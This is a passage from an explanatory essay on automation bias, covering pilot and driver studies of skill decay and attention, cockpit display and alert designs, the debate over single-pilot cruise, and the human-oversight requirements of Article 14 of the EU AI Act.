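Drivers also adapt to reminders. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed 14 people using Tesla's Autopilot for a month and found that they learned to respond quickly to the car's reminders but did not reliably become more attentive in between. The car measured attention largely by pressure on the steering wheel, a check that is easier to satisfy than a camera. Still, the study is more informative than most about how well a remedy holds up over time, because it lasted weeks instead of an afternoon.

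### Keeping the skill to take over

Bainbridge feared that supervisors would lose the skills they would need when the automation failed. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested this in 2014 with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, giving them less and less automation.

The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had mostly survived, even among those who said they seldom practised. Their thinking skills had suffered more. Many had trouble tracking the aircraft's position without the moving map, working out what to do next along the route, and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation flew seemed to keep these skills better. If that is right, attention and skill are linked, because someone who stops following the flight also stops practising how to think about it.

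In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann reported less reassuring results from a study in which 126 airline pilots flew a simulator approach by hand. Those with little recent practice, typically on long-haul routes, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots. The two studies may not conflict, because a pilot can be good enough to land safely and still be less precise than a colleague who lands several times a day.

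US guidance focuses on getting pilots to fly by hand more often. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions are suitable. Its 2022 advisory circular on flight path management recommends that airlines train pilots in manual flying and give them chances to practise it on ordinary flights. Since 2019 FAA training rules have also required simulator practice in recovering from a full stall and in flying by hand with unreliable airspeed, the situation the crew of Air France 447 faced.

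Hand-flying with the map and the programmed route still on the screen would mainly exercise the skill that Casner's pilots had kept. To keep their other skills, pilots would also need to navigate without the computer from time to time, which is harder to arrange on a passenger flight. It adds work for the other pilot, and crews normally have to leave the autopilot holding the altitude in the busy airspace above 29,000 feet. Much of the practice therefore has to happen in simulators, which cost money. Daeunert, who wants controllers to work regularly without their automated aids so that they keep their skills too, says pressure to cut costs tends to erode such training.

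An airline could measure within a year or two whether more practice improves pilots' flying in the simulator, but it could hardly show that the practice prevents accidents, because even a large airline may go decades without one.

### Making the machine easier to read

The design view is that the display should be changed before the person is retrained. Boeing did this on the 747-400, where a green box appears around a mode's name for ten seconds after the mode changes. In a study published in 2007, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Wickens watched 20 airline pilots fly a one-hour simulated flight in that aircraft. The pilots often didn't notice automatic mode changes or check that a mode they had selected was active. Sometimes they looked at the mode display but didn't work out what it meant for the flight.

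Signals that don't depend on where the pilot is looking have done better. In 1999 Aaron Sklar and Sarter gave pilots a vibrating wrist device that signaled unexpected mode changes. These pilots noticed more of the changes, and noticed them faster, than pilots with only the usual visual display. A vibration indicates that something has changed but not what will happen next, so it addresses only part of the problem. Pilots might also stop noticing it after a few hundred mostly uneventful flights, and a single simulator session can't show whether they would.

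McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tried giving people information about the quality of the advice. They returned to the problem of aircraft icing with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that was sometimes wrong. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half could also see its confidence level at each moment.

Pilots who could see the aid's confidence level had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. On the third view, one would expect this because the display makes advice easier to check, showing at a glance which advice is worth verifying. Knowing only that the aid is 70 per cent reliable overall helps little, because it gives the pilot the same reason for doubt every time.

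Displaying an automated aid's confidence helps only if that confidence is lower when the aid is wrong. The software at NATS registered no uncertainty about its match for Deauville, and MCAS acted on a false sensor reading as if it were true. A confidence display on either system would have reassured people when the system was wrong. To be useful, the display needs some measure of the system's own limits, which are often what its designers know least about.

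Better displays have a large advantage over training and reminders because they work on every flight without continued effort. After the Strasbourg crash, Airbus changed the A320's control panel to show the rate of descent with four digits, so that it looks different from a flight path angle. Engineers can also use model checking to look for similar sources of confusion before an aircraft enters service. The cost of redesign and certification comes up front and is high for aircraft that are already flying. Evidence from operations is missing here too, since nobody counted mode errors per flight before and after the change.

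### Removing the fallback, or keeping two pilots

Driverless taxis apply the fourth view in full by having no human fallback in the car. In a less drastic version, the person does the work and the machine steps in, since a machine can watch for a single danger without the lapses that boredom causes in people. Since 2014, many of the US Air Force's F-16 fighters have carried a system that takes control if the pilot is about to fly into the ground, then returns it. Its makers credit it with saving more than ten pilots, a count that comes from years of real flying rather than a controlled trial.

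Airlines have considered a proposal from manufacturers to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. EASA commissioned research on whether this would be safe, and the researchers reported in 2025 that, with today's cockpits, nobody could adequately demonstrate that it would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Their concerns included that a lone pilot might fall asleep or become ill, that the pilots could not cross-check each other, and that a pilot called back from rest in an emergency would be groggy. EASA turned its attention to smarter cockpits instead, and two pilots remain the norm on European airliners.

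A second pilot may add little as a checker. Skitka found that pairs did no better than individuals at catching silent failures, perhaps because each member relied on the other. If two people each missed 31 per cent of these failures independently, roughly the rate in her experiment, both would miss the same one only about 10 per cent of the time.

The case for two pilots rests more on what happens after something goes wrong. The Lion Air crew that survived the MCAS fault had an extra pilot, and on Air France 447 the second co-pilot noticed the climb. The manufacturers' proposal might have left only one pilot in that cockpit while the captain rested. A second pilot is expensive because the airline pays for one on every flight, but this remedy has by far the longest operational record of any of these countermeasures.

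### What European law requires

The European Union has written automation bias into law. Article 14 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in policing and in decisions about public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In particular, the people doing the overseeing must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it is behaving oddly
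- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Another article requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support.

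Awareness is a weak remedy by itself. Bahner and colleagues only warned some students that the aid could fail, and 80 per cent of those students still missed the first failure. The evidence better supports Article 14 where a system gives recommendations, a case it specifically mentions, because Skitka's training on automation bias reduced commission errors. The two-person rule has the same weakness as the Detroit lineup, since one resemblance could fool both officials even if they work separately.

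The Act also leaves open how to tell whether the oversight works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, a much harder test than whether an official has read a warning. Gaube, Langer and colleagues concede that researchers don't yet understand the conditions for effective oversight. They also want oversight to extend beyond the person who sees each case, for example to developers who look for patterns across many decisions. That would suit systems like Rotterdam's, because no caseworker could have found its bias in a single file.

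Organisations will have more time to work this out. Amendments to the Act entered into force in July 2026. According to The National Law Review, they delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as those in policing and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices.
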